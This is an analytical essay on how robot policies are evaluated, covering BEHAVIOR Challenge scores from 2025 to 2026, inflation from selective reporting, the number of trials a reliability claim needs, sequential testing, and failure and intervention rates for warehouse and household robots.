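Two teams can therefore get the same Q-score if one completes more tasks and the other makes more progress on the tasks it fails. On the public trials in 2025, the team SimpleAI Robot completed 14.0% of trials and had a Q-score of 0.194, while the eventual winner completed 11.2% and had a Q-score of 0.261. On the private trials, which decided the ranking, the winner led on both measures.

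The trials test chores the robots have practised. Teams get 200 human demonstrations of every task, and the trials change the positions of the robot and the objects. *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model* (Larchenko, Zarin and Karnatak, 2025) describes the winning 2025 entry, which ignored the written instruction and identified each task by a number instead. This was sensible because the competition had no unfamiliar tasks, but it means the score isn't evidence of how the robot would handle a new request.

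Even a change in an object's position can greatly lower a policy's score. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (Larchenko, Zarin et al., 2026) reports that the newer policy's Q-score for cooking bacon fell from 0.757 to 0. In seven of the ten trials, the bacon tray was on a fridge shelf about 41 centimetres lower than in the demonstrations. The policy also scored zero in the other three trials, so the lower shelf can't fully explain the drop.

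### Results from 2025 to 2026

The 2025 winner, the independent team Robot Learning Collective, had a Q-score of 0.260 on the private test and completed 12.4% of the trials. Its entry was a modified version of π0.5 with a few hand-written rules. One rule reopened the gripper when it had probably closed on nothing. This rule alone roughly doubled success on selected tasks where missed grasps were common.

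Stanford's *2026 BEHAVIOR Challenge* lists 100 tasks in seven houses, up from 50 tasks in three. The number of private trials per task doubled to 20. The time limit fell from twice the average length of the human demonstrations to one and a half times, or from about 13 minutes to about nine on average.

The official winner was a team called The North Star, with a Q-score of 0.683 and 48.2% full-task success. A team of that name came fourth in 2025, with 0.120 and 7.6%. *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes the second-place entry, from the team IF1001. The entry uses a world action model, a network that predicts both the robot's actions and the video its cameras will record. All the results in the table are from the private tests.

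| Entry | Q-score | Full-task success | Average score of failed trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot Learning Collective, 1st in 2025 | 0.260 | 12.4% | 0.16 |
| The North Star, 1st in 2026 | 0.683 | 48.2% | 0.39 |
| IF1001, 2nd in 2026 | 0.615 | 41.2% | 0.35 |
| A²-MEAS, 4th in 2026 | 0.498 | 32.1% | 0.26 |

The last column follows from the formula above. Between the 2025 winner and the 2026 runner-up, the Q-score rose by 0.355 and full-task success by 0.288, so about four fifths of the improvement came from tasks the robot finished.

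Easier new tasks can't explain much of the improvement over the 2025 winner. On public trials of the 50 tasks from 2025, He and colleagues measured a Q-score of 0.588 and 38.1% full-task success for the newer system, despite the shorter time limit. The 2025 winner had 0.261 and 11.2% on its public trials of those tasks. The newer system did only slightly better on the 50 new tasks, with 0.639 and 43.8%.

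### Public scores and private tests

A²-MEAS combines a trained motor policy with a general vision-language model that examines failures and suggests corrections. In its developers' own tests on the public trials, it had a Q-score of 0.641 and completed 454 of 1,000 trials (45.4%), which would have put it ahead of IF1001. On the private test, its Q-score was 0.498 and it completed 32.1% of trials.

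*Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) attributes the drop to a memory limit, which forced the developers to replace the general model, with 27 billion parameters, with one that had 2 billion. But the motor policy's score without a general model also fell, from 0.604 in the public trials to 0.495 in the private test. If the large model had added 0.037 to the policy's score in the private test, as it did in the public trials, the combined score would have been about 0.53, so the smaller model probably explains only about a quarter of the drop.

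Selection may explain some of the rest. The developers chose a policy for each task using earlier evaluations, and the public results come from records "selected from evaluation batches". Suppose a robot completes a task half the time and a team runs three batches of ten trials. With no change in the robot's ability, the average reported success rate would be 63% if the team picked the best batch, and 87.5% if it picked the best of three attempts at each starting state.

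He et al. measured how much picking the best past results inflates their own system's scores. With its configuration fixed in advance, the system had a Q-score of 0.613 and completed 40.9% of public trials. Picking the best past result for each task raised these figures to 0.738 and 55.2%, and picking the best for each starting state raised them to 0.891 and 79.5%. They call these results cherry-picked and treat them as an optimistic upper bound. The system's public score with the fixed configuration was almost identical to its private score, which suggests that re-running a system after choosing its settings removes most of the bias.

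### General models in control

For 14 of the 100 tasks, Larchenko and colleagues replaced their 2026 policy with GPT-6 Astra, a general model that directed the robot by writing short programs to measure positions and set targets for the arms and base. Before the test, the model practised each task on training scenes, which it could save and restore, and kept notes. GPT-6 Astra's Q-score on these tasks was 0.639, compared with 0.108 for the trained policy.

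The team chose tasks on which the policy did badly, so the gap is weak evidence about the other 86 tasks. It is still far too large to result from the selection alone. The team's overall public score rose from 0.392 to 0.446 with part of the Astra results included.

The comparison also leaves out the time Astra takes to respond. The simulation paused while the model ran, whereas in a real kitchen the pan would keep heating. The time limit counted only simulated time. A typical trial took 38 minutes, about 17 times as long as the simulated action, and cost tens of dollars.

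Another system, described by He and colleagues, used GPT-6 Astra on all 100 tasks and completed 37% of them, with one trial per task. Preparation and execution took more than 400 minutes per task on average. With so few trials, the system's true success rate could be above or below IF1001's 41%.

*Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that explored each of six difficult BEHAVIOR tasks for 128 trials and wrote its own control programs. Its average Q-score was 0.465, compared with 0.082 for the 2025 winner. Its scores on individual tasks ranged from 0.09 for getting organised for work to 1.0 for loading a car. By late 2026, the 2025 winner was a weak comparison, because IF1001's system had averaged about 0.54 on the same six tasks in its public trials.

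### Tidying a bathroom and cooking a brisket

Tasks with similar Q-scores can have very different full-task success rates. The next table gives three examples from the public trials of A²-MEAS.

| Task | Q-score | Trials completed | Average score of failed trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cook a brisket | 0.733 | 7 of 10 | 0.11 |
| Tidy the bathroom | 0.700 | 2 of 10 | 0.63 |
| Store food | 0.838 | 1 of 10 | 0.82 |

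The robot usually either cooked the brisket or achieved almost nothing. In the bathroom, it usually completed most of the task but left something undone. Of the three tasks, storing food had the highest Q-score but the lowest full-task success rate.

The number of goal conditions explains part of the difference. If a task has k conditions and the robot meets each one independently with probability Q, it completes the task with probability Qᵏ. The published scores would fit three conditions for the brisket, four for the bathroom and eight for storing food. With these counts, the formula gives success rates of 39%, 24% and 24%.

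The two successes in ten trials for the bathroom and one in ten for the food are compatible with the predictions. The brisket result is well above its prediction, which would be expected if one early step, such as grasping the meat, determines whether the robot meets all the conditions or almost none.

When a task has several separate conditions, a modest rise in the Q-score can produce a large rise in full-task success. IF1001's system averaged a Q-score of 0.87 on the bathroom task over three rounds of public trials. For four independent conditions, the formula predicts that the system would complete 56% of trials, and it completed 19 of 30 (63%).

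The value of partial success depends on the chore. If a robot puts away seven of eight toys, a person only has to pick up the last one, but if it leaves meat half cooked, the person may have to throw the meat away. The Q-score weights every condition of a task equally, regardless of how much each one matters to the household.

### Working backwards to a success rate per stage

If all n stages of a task have the same success rate p, we can calculate p by taking the nth root of the full-task success rate S.

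He et al. divide the 100 tasks into 1,120 stages, or 11.2 per task. With S = 0.412, p is about 0.92, so the robot fails about 7.6% of the stages it reaches. The same calculation gives a p of 0.83 for the 2025 winner, so the failure rate per stage would have roughly halved while full-task success more than tripled. Completing 90% of trials would require a p of about 0.99, which means cutting the failure rate per stage by another factor of eight.

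The figure of 0.92 is only an illustration, because the stages are equal slices of time, each about 30 seconds long, and a boundary can fall in the middle of a grasp. Larchenko and colleagues compared similar slices with human labels for the steps in the demonstrations. In 57% of the slices, no single step took up more than half the time. The slice boundaries were no closer to the step boundaries than random ones would have been.

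The team therefore grouped the labelled steps into 413 stages, about four per task. With these stages, the same 41.2% success rate implies a p of about 0.81. Neither value is more correct, since p depends on how the task is divided.

Tasks also differ too much for a single value of p to describe them all. In three rounds of public trials, IF1001's system completed two tasks in all 30 trials and failed every trial of at least eight others. Suppose it completed each task in one half of the set 82.4% of the time and never completed the rest. The average would still be 41.2%, but no task would have a p of 0.92. In the first half p would be 0.98, and in the other half at least one stage of each task would always fail.

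Finally, the robot can retry within a trial until time runs out. The inferred p therefore includes successes on retries, and a robot that works correctly but too slowly counts as having failed a stage.

### Is length itself the obstacle?

The 2025 winners argued that the length of a task "does not appear to be a fundamental obstacle". In their view, the extra steps in longer tasks make full success harder, but partial success remains achievable. They also found that tasks with no successes usually contained one tricky step, such as a very precise movement or an order of actions that the policy couldn't quite follow.

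Partial credit is weak evidence for this view, because how it changes with task length depends on how the task's goals are connected. The table shows what happens if each step succeeds 90% of the time, independently of the others, and adds one goal condition.

| Steps | Full-task success | Partial credit if the robot stops at its first failure | Partial credit if it can carry on |
|---|---|---|---|
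| 5 | 59% | 74% | 90% |
| 10 | 35% | 59% | 90% |
| 20 | 12% | 40% | 90% |

A robot that puts toys in a box can miss one and continue, so its partial credit doesn't fall as the task gets longer. But if a robot has to open a cupboard before it can do anything else, it loses all the later credit when the door stays shut. Steady partial credit on long tasks may therefore show only that their goals don't depend on one another.

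Comparing individual tasks provides better support. In their introduction, Larchenko and colleagues cited turning on a radio as a simple task and cooking a hot dog as a complex one. In 2026, IF1001's system cooked the hot dogs in 26 of 30 public trials but turned on the radio in only 20.

Systems can also differ greatly on a task of fixed length. IF1001's system installed smoke detectors in 2 of 30 trials, while A²-MEAS succeeded in all ten of its own. The GPT-6 Astra agent had a perfect Q-score, while the trained policy had 0.10. A specific difficulty seems to have stopped the weaker systems.

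Other results fit the expected pattern that tasks with more steps fail more often. IF1001 succeeded in 29 of 30 trials at making microwave popcorn, which has five time-based stages. It succeeded in only 2 of 30 at assembling gift baskets, which has 15, although its average Q-score on that task was 0.71.

Length could still make each step harder, because a long task can reach the same step in many different ways. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* counted 6,849 distinct sequences of three consecutive operations in the demonstrations. Of these, 63% appeared in at most five demonstrations, but they made up only 3.7% of all occurrences. A demonstration contains about ten sequences on average. If the rare ones were spread at random, about a third of demonstrations would include at least one, and longer tasks would include more. A robot that makes mistakes will also produce sequences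 that appear in no demonstration.

The 2025 winners were probably right that length alone doesn't make a task impossible, but it is less clear that a step is equally hard in a short task and a long one. To test this, researchers could give robots the same opening steps in short and long versions of a task, as Zhao did with language models.

### Damage, resets and selected videos

A BEHAVIOR trial can't score less than zero, so a robot that stands still and one that damages the kitchen can get the same score. In failed trials of A²-MEAS, a garden cart tipped over, a lamp fell into a gap between pieces of furniture, and chopped food scattered into the sink. Larchenko and colleagues labelled some of their 2025 failures "catastrophic error" because the robot had made such a mess that it could no longer complete the task. A household would need a separate count of such damage, including any in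 successful trials.

A success rate also does not show near misses. A robot that sets a glass down a centimetre from the table's edge gets the same credit as one that puts it in the middle. If the glass falls in one such placement out of 50, ten trials will probably not include a fall. Recording the distance to the edge would reveal the problem much sooner.

The time limit is stricter than it looks because it is one and a half times the length of human demonstrations that contain almost no failed attempts. When a demonstrator failed a step, the data collectors returned the simulation to the start of that step and didn't count the failed attempt. A robot that misses a grasp has to use some of its allotted time to try again.

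Software can reset the simulated house between trials in seconds, but a person usually has to reset the scene for a physical robot. In the real-robot experiments of Huang and colleagues, the agent judged its own success, but a person reset the scene between trials. A success rate from such trials leaves out the person's time, which could exceed the time the robot saves. It also doesn't measure how well the robot would do if it had to start its next job in the mess left by the last one.

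Videos and totals can hide failures too. A²-MEAS reports that its physical robot has made more than a hundred cups of pour-over coffee, at about four minutes each, but this total doesn't give a success rate without the number of attempts. Its test of two steps in the process is more informative. After a failed grasp and a return to an earlier position, the robot completed one step in 94 of 100 trials with a trained correction module and in 14 of 100 without it. For the other step, it succeeded in 82 trials with the module and 8 without it. These are rates of recovery from one kind of failure, so they don't show how often the robot makes a whole cup without help. Robot Learning Collective shows both successful and failed trials on its project page and links to videos and scores for all of them, so viewers can check whether the successes are typical.

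Simulated success may not carry over to hardware. GPT-6 Astra located objects in BEHAVIOR from simulated depth images, and in 3,598 checks the largest error was about a thousandth of a millimetre. Physical depth cameras are far less accurate, especially on glass and shiny metal.

The motor policy in A²-MEAS succeeded in 94% of trials on RoboTwin 2.0, a simulated benchmark of short two-armed tasks, but in only 58% on 12 physical tabletop tasks. The tasks were different, so the gap doesn't measure only what simulation leaves out. Although the physical tasks were also fairly short and the policy had 200 training examples of each, it unpacked a parcel in only 5 of 20 trials and fetched and returned medicine in 4 of 20.

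## How many trials a reliability claim needs

The physical robot that unpacked a parcel in 5 of 20 trials had a measured success rate of 25%. Its true rate, the share it would reach over an unlimited number of similar trials, could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 49%, the 95% confidence interval. If researchers repeated the 20-trial experiment many times and calculated an interval each time, at least 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

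The simplest formula for the interval takes the measured rate p̂ and the number of trials n:

p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂) / n)

*RoboLab* (Yang, Dagli and colleagues, 2026) puts the margin of error for ten trials at about 30 percentage points if the success rate is near 50% and 19 points if it is near 90%. The interval around 90% would extend to 109%, which is impossible. If a robot succeeds in all ten trials, the formula gives a margin of zero, even though ten successes don't prove that the robot never fails. Gao and colleagues recommend the Wilson or Clopper–Pearson interval for rates near 0% or 100%.

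The Clopper–Pearson interval contains the true success rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. A robot with success rate p succeeds in all of 20 trials with probability p²⁰. This probability falls to 2.5% when p = 0.025^(1/20), or 0.832, so the 95% interval runs from 83.2% to 100%. The cutoff is 2.5% because a two-sided interval allows half of the 5% error at each end. If only the lower end matters, the whole 5% can go there, which gives a one-sided bound of 86.1%.

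A robot that succeeds in all 20 trials of a skill might therefore still fail about one time in six. Suppose the skill is placing a cup on a shelf, and a plan includes ten placements. If each placement succeeds 83.2% of the time, the product rule gives the plan a success rate of about 16%.

### Trials without a failure

To support a claim that a robot succeeds at least 99% of the time, a tester needs enough clean trials to make a worse robot's luck implausible. At one-sided 95% confidence, n failure-free trials are enough if pⁿ is at most 0.05, so

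n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln p

Because ln 0.05 is close to −3, the required number of trials, n, is roughly 3 divided by the failure rate. A tester who plans to tolerate one failure needs about 60% more trials.

| Claimed success rate | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | about 4,740 |

If a trial takes five minutes, 2,995 of them take about 250 hours, not counting the time to reset the scene.

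A robot also has to be much more reliable than the claim to have a good chance of passing the test. One that succeeds in 99% of trials has only a 5% chance of getting through 299 trials without a failure. Even at 99.9%, the chance is only 74%.

The tester has to choose the number of trials and the number of failures allowed before starting. Suppose someone plans 299 trials, sees one failure, and extends the test to 473 trials, hoping for no more. A robot with a true success rate of 99% can then pass with either no failures in 299 trials or one in 473, so its chance of passing rises from 5% to 7.6%.

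### Testing the steps or the whole task

Multiplying success rates across the steps of a plan magnifies the uncertainty in each rate. If a robot grasps a cup in 45 of 50 trials, the 95% interval for that skill runs from 78% to 97%. A plan with ten such grasps has an estimated success rate of 35%, but raising the ends of the interval to the tenth power gives a range of 9% to 71%.

The range is narrower if the ten steps use different skills and each skill has its own 50 trials, because the errors in ten separate estimates are unlikely to all fall in the same direction. With 45 successes for each skill, every estimate has a relative standard error of about 4.7%. Independent relative errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives about 15% for the product of the ten estimates. The interval for the plan's success rate is then roughly 26% to 47%.

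With no failures at all, the calculation is simpler. If ten skills have true rates p₁ to p₁₀, the chance that each passes 20 trials is

p₁²⁰ × p₂²⁰ × ... × p₁₀²⁰ = (p₁ × p₂ × ... × p₁₀)²⁰

The right-hand side depends only on the plan's success rate. The lower bound for the plan is therefore 83.2%, the same as after 20 clean trials of the whole plan, which also take 200 steps. When all ten steps relied on one skill, the bound was 16%.

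Testing skills separately takes fewer trials, mainly because the results can be reused across plans. A robot with ten skills can carry out hundreds of plans, and engineers can't test each plan 20 times. Separate tests also provide as much data on a plan's last skill as on its first.

But this saving depends on sound handovers between skills. Rui and colleagues' robot did well in isolated tests of most skills but poorly in full household tasks. Ten thousand more isolated attempts would have narrowed the intervals for its skills' success rates without revealing the problem. A modest number of full trials can reveal it. If the skill tests predict 90% success on the full task and the robot completes only 12 of 20 trials, the prediction is probably wrong, because a robot with a true 90% success rate would do that badly less than once in 2,000 sets of 20 trials.

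### Telling 60% from 70%

Researchers more often want to know whether a new policy beats an old one. Both measured rates are then uncertain, so the comparison needs more trials. The usual calculation allows a 5% chance of declaring a difference when there is none, and asks for an 80% chance of detecting a real one. If m is the average of the two true rates p₁ and p₂, each policy needs

n = [1.96√(2m(1 − m)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

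For 60% and 70%, this gives 356 trials per policy, a figure Gao and colleagues also cite. Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number, to about 1,470 for 60% and 65%. With 50 trials per policy, researchers would detect the difference between 60% and 70% less than one time in five.

Yang and colleagues recommend at least 100 simulated trials per task to detect differences in success rate of less than ten percentage points. On a single task, 100 trials would distinguish a 60% success rate from a 70% one only about a third of the time. The recommendation makes more sense for their benchmark as a whole, which averages results over 120 tasks.

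Starting both policies from the same conditions can reduce the number of trials needed to compare them, because a difficult cup position then affects both. Abuelsamen (2026), in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, calculates that 57 matched pairs are enough to detect a gap of 20 percentage points in success rate. This is right if one policy succeeds and the other fails in about 30% of the pairs. Without matching, distinguishing a 60% success rate from an 80% one takes about 82 trials per policy.

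### The Toyota protocol

*A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), from the Toyota Research Institute, is one of the most careful comparisons on real robots. The team tested whether a policy trained on many tasks and then adapted to one does better than a policy trained on that task alone. They ran 1,800 real trials and over 47,000 simulated ones. Each policy had 50 real trials, or nominally 200 simulated ones, per task and test condition.

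The team grouped the real trials into bundles. In each bundle, the policies ran in random order, once each, from the same arrangement of objects. An operator restored the arrangement by matching the live camera view to a stored picture, and didn't know which policy was controlling the robot. Therefore, neither changes in the afternoon light nor the operator's hopes for the new policy would consistently favour one policy over another.

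When the team compared several policies on a task, it made the threshold for each pair stricter to keep the overall chance of a false positive at 5%. It did not correct for comparisons across tasks, so a chart with many tasks could still include a few false differences.

Reviewers checked the scores of about 27% of nearly 2,700 real trials and disagreed with the original success judgement in 2.3% of those they checked. Random errors of this size matter little when comparing a policy that succeeds 30% of the time with one that succeeds 70% of the time. They would undermine a claim of 99% success, because the scoring errors could outnumber the robot's failures.

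Fifty trials per policy are enough to detect only large effects. When success rates are near 50%, two policies have to differ by about 28 percentage points for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The adapted policy had a measurably higher rate of full success on two of three familiar real tasks and on two of five new, longer ones. On the other four tasks, the test couldn't distinguish the two policies, which doesn't mean they were equally good. The team warns that many robotics papers may be measuring statistical noise, and its own results support that warning.

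### Stopping when the answer is clear

A fixed number of trials is wasteful when one policy is obviously better. But if researchers run an ordinary significance test after every few trials and stop at the first positive result, they are more likely to get a false positive. Testing at five evenly spaced points raises a nominal 5% false positive rate to about 14%.

A sequential test accounts in advance for repeated checks of the results as trials accumulate. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) introduces one called STEP for pass-or-fail results. Evaluators choose a maximum number of trials, and STEP divides the permitted 5% error rate among all the points at which they might stop. In a towel-folding test, two versions of a policy succeeded in 56% and 92% of 50 trials. STEP would have identified the better version after 19 to 23 trials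 of each, depending on the maximum chosen.

Policies with similar success rates still take many trials to tell apart. Two policies that put a carrot on a plate succeeded in 68% and 76% of trials, and STEP didn't detect a difference after 100 trials of each. If those were the true rates, a test with a fixed number of trials would need about 490 per policy for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

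Graded scores can shorten a test further, since two failed trials may differ in how far the robot got. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, built a sequential test for scores between 0 and 1, called N-SCORE. It keeps a running measure of evidence, X, which starts at 1. After each pair of trials, it updates X as follows:

new X = X × [1 + ξ × (new policy's score − old policy's score)]

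Here ξ is a number between 0 and 1 that the method chooses from earlier trials. The test declares the new policy better once X reaches 20. If the new policy is no better, X doesn't grow on average, and by a theorem about such sequences, the chance that X ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20.

Suppose ξ stays at 0.5. Each pair in which only the new policy succeeds multiplies X by 1.5, so eight such pairs in a row are enough to reach 20. If both policies fail, pass-or-fail scoring leaves X unchanged, but graded scores of 0.9 for the new policy and 0.4 for the other would multiply X by 1.25.

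Snyder and colleagues replayed the Toyota results for ten long tasks, five real and five simulated, to see when each method would have ended testing. Sequential pass-or-fail tests would have saved 16% to 25% of the real trials and 25% to 35% of the simulated ones. Graded scores would have saved about 45% and 70%, respectively. On an apple-cutting task, pass-or-fail tests did not identify a better policy in 50 trials per policy, while graded scores did after 29.

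However, graded scores can favour a different policy from full-task success, as with the two robots that cleared a table. Researchers who need completed tasks should therefore still test full-task success. *AnyRank* (2026) extends sequential testing to ranking several policies.

### Adding simulated trials

Simulated trials are cheap, but their average can be wrong. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, correct it with a small number of pairs, each consisting of a real trial and a simulated copy. In its simplest form, the estimate is

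average of many simulated trials + average of (real − simulated) over the pairs

If a robot averages 0.72 over 700 simulated trials but scores 0.10 lower in reality than in simulation across 60 paired trials, its estimated real-world average is 0.62. The simulation can overstate performance without biasing this estimate, but it helps only if it predicts which objects and positions will be difficult.

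The researchers tested this with about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and two policies. When the correlation between real and simulated scores was 0.72, the method needed over 25% fewer real tests for an equally narrow interval. At a correlation of 0.59, it needed over 20% fewer. In a third case, where the robot started only from easier positions, the correlation was about −0.05 and the method did not reduce the number of real tests needed.

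More simulation can't reduce the uncertainty to zero, because the correction still depends on 60 pairs. In the best case, 700 additional simulated evaluations narrowed the average interval from 0.187 to 0.16. That is a modest gain for the work of building a matching simulator, with a 3D model of every object. That work would be more worthwhile for a laboratory that reuses the simulator for many policies.

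### When 50 trials are not 50 observations

All these calculations assume that trials are independent and come from the conditions the claim describes. Gao and colleagues note that trials can be correlated because they share a setup or an operator. For instance, if one operator always places the cup with its handle towards the robot, 50 successes provide little evidence about other positions.

Suppose a robot tries each object m times, and ρ is the correlation between the results of two trials with the same object. The n trials are then worth about as much as

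n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With five cups, ten trials per cup and ρ = 0.2, 50 trials are worth about 18. Even unlimited trials with the same five cups would be worth no more than 25, so a sixth cup is soon more useful than another attempt with the first.

In an extreme example from *EndoRSI* (2026), the best policy guided an endoscope through tissue in 21 of 21 attempts, but the tissue came from only three specimens. If the attempts were independent, the 95% interval for the success rate would start at 84%. If the specimen alone determined the outcome, there would be only three observations, and the interval would start at 29%. The right lower bound is probably between the two, and the paper correctly treats the seven attempts per specimen as repetitions. In this set of tests, the best policy also went first on every specimen and the oldest policy went last, so any deterioration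 of the tissue would have favoured the best policy. Toyota's random order avoids this problem.

The same problem arises when a robot does one job after another without a reset, because each job starts in the state earlier jobs left. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026) therefore advises researchers to count whole runs as observations or to account for the dependence between jobs within a run.

Long tests can also change the robot. *RoboPSer* (2026), a study of robot hands that spin pens, cut some tests from 50 trials to between 10 and 40 to limit wear and motor heating. A claim of 99.9% reliability would need 2,995 trials without a failure, and by the end the fingers might grip differently. Simulated robots don't wear out, but their software changes. *How Much Has Embodied AI Progressed?* (2026) reports that π0 went from 11 to 37 successes out of 50 on one task because a simulator update changed the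 starting scene.

Choosing the best version after the test inflates its score, as choosing the best past results did for the BEHAVIOR systems. Researchers save many copies of a network, called checkpoints, during training. Suppose ten checkpoints all have a true success rate of 80%, and each gets 20 independent trials. About half the time, at least one checkpoint will succeed in 19 or more of its trials. An interval calculated from that score alone would be misleading because it doesn't account for the other nine tests. The chosen checkpoint therefore needs new trials.

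An interval also describes only the network tested, not the method that produced it. Toyota's intervals leave out the variation between training runs, and *RoboPSer* had only one run per learning method on real hardware. A second training run with the same data might produce a noticeably better or worse policy.

More trials can't correct for a narrow test. In *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) changed the starting positions of blocks in CALVIN, a simulated benchmark that chains five tasks. The new positions stayed within the range used in training, yet one policy's average fell from 4.17 completed tasks to 3.14. On LIBERO, another simulated benchmark, they drew new starting states by the original procedure, and three policies' scores changed by less than a percentage point. LIBERO's fixed test set therefore seems to be a fair sample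 of a limited range of conditions.

### What papers report

Most published results fall well short of Toyota's protocol. *PhAIL* reviewed 13 papers that tested VLAs on real robots and found that they typically ran 10 to 20 trials per condition. None reported a confidence interval or a paired test. Abuelsamen's survey of 113 papers on learned control of robot hands found a trial count in only 70, though it may have missed a few.

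Simulated benchmarks allow many more trials, but the reported improvements are often small. Jiang and colleagues compared new records on several benchmarks with the previous best scores and calculated whether each gain would be statistically significant for any individual trial results consistent with the reported scores.

| Benchmark | Records with provably significant gains |
|---|---|
| LIBERO | 19.8% |
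| SimplerEnv | 19.7% |
| RoboCasa | 53.3% |
| RoboTwin 2.0 | 73.7% |

The other four fifths of the LIBERO records may still reflect real differences. Most papers publish only an average, but whether the difference between two averages is statistically significant can depend on whether the policies failed in the same trials. If papers also published the result of every trial, readers could settle many of these cases without running the robot again.

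## Reliability over hours of continuous work

A warehouse manager needs to know how often someone will have to help a robot, which depends on how fast the robot works and how often its attempts fail. Engineers therefore also measure reliability in time. The mean time between failures is a robot's total working time divided by the number of failures. The mean time between interventions is the total working time divided by the number of times a person has to help, reset or take over from the robot.

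### One pick every ten seconds

Suppose a robot moves an item from a bin to a conveyor every ten seconds, which makes 2,880 picks in an eight-hour shift.

| Success per pick | Mean time between failures | Failures per shift | Shifts without a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 17 minutes | 29 | almost none |
| 99.9% | 2.8 hours | 2.9 | 6% |
| 99.99% | 28 hours | 0.3 | 75% |

The last column shows the result of the product rule for 2,880 steps. To complete nine shifts in ten without a failure, the robot could fail on only about one pick in 27,000.

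The mean gap between failures is longer than a typical one, as with the number of steps before a first failure. At 99.9% success per pick, half of the gaps are shorter than 1.9 hours.

A failure doesn't always lead to an intervention. If the robot with 99% success per pick detects nine in ten of its failures and corrects them by retrying, a person has to help only once every 2.8 hours. Other failures cause no intervention because nobody notices them. A long time between interventions can therefore mean that the robot recovers well or that nobody is watching it closely.

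### Repair time and the number of robots per person

Availability is the share of time in which a robot is able to work:

availability = working time / (working time + repair time)

Repair time includes the wait for help. A robot that needs help every 17 minutes and is working again after two minutes has an availability of 89%, the same as one that needs help every 2.8 hours but then stands idle for 20 minutes. A helper who responds ten times as fast can thus make up for a policy that fails ten times as often. The formula leaves out planned stops such as charging, which should be recorded separately.

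Repair time also limits how many robots one person can supervise. If each robot works for an average of T minutes between interventions, and each intervention takes the person an average of R minutes, then T/R working robots together need an intervention every R minutes on average, which takes up all of the person's time. With T at 16.7 minutes and R at two minutes, one person can keep at most 8.3 robots working on average.

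In practice the number is lower because robots have to wait when several stop at once. The next table comes from a standard queueing calculation in which working and repair times vary randomly around those two averages.

| Robots per person | Average number working | Availability of each robot | Share of time the person is busy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 89% | 11% |
| 4 | 3.4 | 86% | 41% |
| 8 | 6.2 | 78% | 75% |
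| 12 | 7.8 | 65% | 94% |

Going from 8 robots to 12 adds only 1.6 working robots. If the robots needed help every 2.8 hours, the limit would rise from 8.3 to 83. Halving the time each intervention takes raises the limit as much as doubling the time between interventions. Improving an error message or shortening a walk may also be easier than improving the policy.

Companies seldom publish either quantity, but some disclose how many staff they assign to their robots. 胡 (2026), in *给机器人算“绩效”*, reports that the Chinese robot maker AGIBOT began its large deployments with one worker per robot and later reached one for every three. Its target for the end of 2026 was one for every ten. A worker can spend at most 20 minutes an hour on each of three robots, or six minutes on each of ten. These workers also deal with empty batteries, damage and new programs, so the ratio doesn't directly measure how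 often the policies fail.

AI models might eventually take over some of the supervision. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team had general models supervise VLAs and found that newer models were better at recognising when a proposed action would fail. The supervised system still did worse than the VLA alone, although the best supervisors closed most of the gap. But on tasks the VLA couldn't do by itself, the strongest models improved the results. A supervisor like this could reduce calls for help on difficult jobs but would currently add failures on routine ones.

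### Records from warehouses and laundries

*Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a review of the evidence on robots at work for the research institute Epoch AI, puts the reliability of warehouse robots that pick items or unload boxes above 99%, and possibly at 99.9%. These figures come from interviews with roboticists, not from published logs. At those rates, a robot that picks every ten seconds could fail anywhere from three to 29 times a shift, a range too wide for planning how many staff to hire.

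The time between failures also depends on what counts as a failure. The warehouse robot in *Stow* produced a defect in 4.8% of its attempts, mostly by dropping items. At a little over 300 packed items an hour, that is about one defect every three and a half minutes. But a dropped item doesn't necessarily stop the robot. If only damaged items count, the time between failures is well over an hour.

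Totals don't establish reliability either. According to Robotics & Automation News' *Boston Dynamics says its Stretch robots have autonomously unloaded 50 million boxes* (2026), the Stretch fleet handles about 800,000 boxes a week. That would mean 8,000 failures a week at 99% reliability and 800 at 99.9%. The volume shows that customers find the robots worth using. Rivière and Denain sometimes infer high reliability from sustained use, which is risky because a customer might keep a robot that fails often if each failure has minor consequences.

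As a manufacturing example, Rivière and Denain cite the battery maker CATL's claim that its humanoids insert connectors into battery packs with 99% reliability at human speed. The job is difficult because the connectors are on flexible cables. If a pack needed ten such connectors and nobody checked them, about one pack in ten would have a fault.

Household work was much further behind in their February 2026 review. Of six household tasks, they rated folding laundry and tidying a bedroom as validated in the laboratory. Watering plants, cleaning a kitchen and taking out the trash still had significant limits in the laboratory, and cooking was at an early research stage. None of the six had reached what they call pilot deployment.

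The best evidence of sustained work in their household category comes from DYNA Robotics, whose robot folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours. The company reports a 99.4% success rate and no interventions, which means about five badly folded napkins, or one every four to five hours. The picking robot, with 99.9% success per pick, fails every 2.8 hours. The napkin robot goes longer between failures only because it works slowly, handling about one napkin every 100 seconds, and it fails on six times as many items per thousand. Reports that measure reliability in hours should therefore also give the number of items handled.

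By the same reasoning as for trials without a failure, 24 hours without an intervention shows with 95% confidence only that the mean time between interventions is at least about eight hours. A robot with a mean of eight hours would complete an eight-hour shift without help only 37% of the time.

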